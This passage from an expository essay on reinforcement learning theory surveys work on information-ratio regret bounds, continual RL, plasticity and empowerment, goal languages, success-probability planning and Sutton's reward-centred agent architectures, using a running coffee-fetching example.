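Suppose an agent has to fetch 1,000 cups from four coffee machines of unknown quality, and each cup earns a reward between 0 and 1. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one possible set of qualities at random from its current beliefs and goes to the machine that would be best if those were the true qualities. The information ratio is then at most about 0.35 times the number of machines. If the agent's beliefs make each machine equally likely to be the best, learning the target (which machine is best) takes 2 bits, and the expected loss is at most about 53. If the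 agent is already 90% sure of one machine and considers the other three equally likely, learning the target takes 0.63 bits and the bound falls to 29.

The bound therefore includes an explicit term for the prior. But it limits only the expected loss, which is an average over possible environments weighted by the prior. If Bob's 90% confidence is misplaced, his actual loss can exceed the bound, so the bound doesn't rule out the kind of failure that dogmatic priors caused in AIXI.

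The choice of target matters most when there are many options. With a million machines and 10,000 cups, the same bound is far above 10,000 and therefore useless. Bob could instead aim for the first machine on his list whose quality is within 0.1 of the best. If one machine in ten meets this standard and their qualities are independent, his expected loss is at most about 3,600, however many machines there are. This includes the 1,000 he may lose by settling for a slightly worse machine. A lower standard wouldn't help if only one machine worked at all, because he would have to try the machines one by one, as with the lock.

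### Agents that never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) precisely define endless adaptation in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The designer chooses a set of behaviours, called the basis, which might contain one behaviour for each possible setting of a neural network's weights. An agent learns by switching between these behaviours in response to experience. A problem is continual if all the best agents keep switching forever.

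Abel and colleagues prove that no behaviour in the basis of a continual problem is optimal. If one were, an agent that adopted it from the start and never switched would be among the best agents, which the definition of a continual problem rules out. Suppose the coffee machine has a one-in-1,000 chance at each step of moving to another of the building's ten floors, and the basis contains one behaviour for each floor, "go to floor k". If Bob settles on any one of these behaviours, he will go to the wrong floor most of the time.

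In one experiment, a grid world switched at a constant rate among ten sets of rules and rewards. One Q-learner always corrected its estimates by the same fraction of each error, while another gradually reduced this fraction to zero. The first earned more reward on average because it could still adapt after a switch.

Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. Alice could add to the basis the behaviour "return to the floor where you last found coffee, and search the others if the machine has gone". If this rule is optimal, Bob can follow it forever without switching, so the office problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual problem stops being continual under some change of basis. They argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which behaviours a designer can include. This is a reasonable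 defence, but an agent still "never stops learning" only relative to a particular description of its design.

### Influence in both directions

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure influence without reference to goals. An agent's empowerment is how much it can influence what it will observe, and its plasticity is how much its observations can influence what it does. Both are measured in bits of information. Since the agent and the environment each receive signals and send signals back, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

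They also prove a conservation law. Given what happened earlier, the information that a sequence of actions shares with a sequence of observations equals the influence of the actions on the observations plus the influence of the observations on the actions. Suppose that on each of ten steps, a lamp shows red or green and Bob then presses one of two buttons. If the lamp is random and he always presses the matching button, ten bits flow from the lamp to Bob. If he presses at random and the lamp shows his previous choice, nine bits flow the other way. The two flows can't total more than ten bits, so greater influence in one direction can leave less room for influence in the other.

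This law holds whatever Bob is trying to do, which also limits its use, because Bob can be as responsive as possible by copying the lamp without delivering any coffee. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat seems to qualify, since it responds to the temperature and also changes it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something like a thermostat has agency depends on the frame of reference. Choosing a frame includes deciding where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. If Alice counts Bob's motors as part of him, faster motors make him a better agent, but if she counts them as part of his environment, they make his environment easier. She therefore has to choose the boundary before she can measure how much of his success comes from the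 agent.

### The same goal in different forms

How Alice writes down a goal can also affect how easily Bob pursues it. Abel and Ho treat rewards as the form of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning, and they compare goal languages on what they can express and what they make easy. They rate distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the distribution of returns instead of only the average, as no more expressive than Markov reward but better for generalisation. They also rate simple logical goals as no more expressive than Markov reward, but Alice can combine these goals with "and", "or" and "not".

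Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned two routes to a big cheese, one via a small blue cheese and the other via a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning, it can collect all three. A reward of 1 for each cheese would support this, because the rewards add up.

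People also choose between equivalent forms of a goal. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" may lead to much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for because one can start from a single dish rather than from all the restaurants one could avoid.

### Planning without a reward function

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to eliminate the reward function. They replace it with two functions, one for the probability that an action achieves the goal and one for the probability that it respects all constraints. The agent then maximises its probability of success, κ, which satisfies

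κ(x) = max over a of [f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) × Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′)]

Here f₁ is the probability of reaching the goal now without violating a constraint, and f₂ is the probability of neither reaching the goal nor violating a constraint, so that the attempt continues. Among equally reliable policies, the agent chooses the fastest.

The equation is a Bellman equation with f₁ as the reward and f₂ as a discount factor that varies by step, so it departs less from reward than it seems to. Its values are the same as those from a checker that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reliability takes strict priority over speed, which only decides between equally reliable policies, so a single Markov reward can generally only approximate this preference.

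For each policy, the agent stores the probability that an attempt will succeed or fail at each place and time, and it can chain these records together. If Bob reaches the coffee machine after three steps with probability 0.9, and gets back in five more with probability 0.8, he will deliver the coffee after eight steps with probability 0.72. If Alice is leaving after seven, he can tell that the coffee would come too late. A discounted value wouldn't show this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan has a value of 0.72 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.31, the same as a certain delivery after eleven steps.

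Ringstrom and Schrater also show how to plan when an agent must keep track of many things. In their example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain pass and avoid dying of thirst. With 100 positions, 50 levels of thirst and ten yes-or-no facts about its errands, there are 5.12 million combinations. They prove that the agent's predictions split into separate parts if, among other conditions, everything it does on the way to a goal affects the other quantities in the same way. For example, if the badger gets thirsty at the same rate wherever it walks, it can plan its route over 100 positions and work out separately how thirsty it will be on arrival.

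They argue that reward maximisation conflicts with this kind of flexible planning, because a value function ties what the agent has learned to one fixed measure of success. This is a fair criticism of an agent that learns only values, but an agent that maximises reward can also store such predictions, like the agent that predicted coffees and spills separately.

### The case for keeping reward central

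In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human data won't take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might receive rewards based on its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. The user's feedback would adjust how much each signal counts, so the reward could change as the user's wishes became clearer.

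The essay keeps reward central, but it also calls for better exploration, value estimates, world models and long-term planning, which are all parts of the agent. Its emphasis on lifelong streams of experience fits well with the criticism of treating learning as a search for a final solution.

Sutton has been more specific about agent design elsewhere. In 2022 he proposed a common model of a decision-maker with four parts: perception, which summarises the situation; a policy; a value function; and a model that predicts the consequences of actions. In 2025 he presented the OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture, which adds a way for the agent to set its own subproblems. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop. The agent finds features of its experience that seem important, learns an option for reaching each one, learns to predict where each option leads, and plans with these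 predictions.

For example, Bob might notice that standing at the coffee machine often matters, learn a reliable way to get there, and later use the same skill to fetch tea. The main reward still defines success, but Bob creates many of the intermediate goals himself. Sutton wants the designer to provide general learning methods and let the agent learn about coffee machines itself.

### Substance and emphasis

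Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Precup and Singh, who wrote the reward-is-enough hypothesis with Silver and Sutton, also helped define continual reinforcement learning, and that definition assumes that a reward function captures all of an agent's goals. In the theorems about small memories and the price of information, success is also measured by reward. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues say that they echo a 2022 call by Sutton, and they quote his textbook with Andrew Barto to support treating learning as endless improvement. Sutton's architectures are proposals for the missing model of an agent.

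They disagree more seriously about which goals are legitimate. If Alice declines to compare justice with happiness, Abel and colleagues would prefer a goal language that lets her do so, whereas a single reward necessarily ranks the two. Better learning algorithms can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on whether declining to compare is a reasonable attitude or an unfinished decision.

Ringstrom and Schrater's claim that reward hinders flexible planning is easier to test. An experimenter could give two agents the same stored predictions, have one maximise reward and the other maximise its probability of success, and then change the errand from fetching coffee to fetching tea. If both adapted equally fast, the flexibility would come from the stored predictions rather than from the absence of reward. On errands that either succeed or fail, the two agents would solve the same equation,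 so they should choose equally reliable plans.
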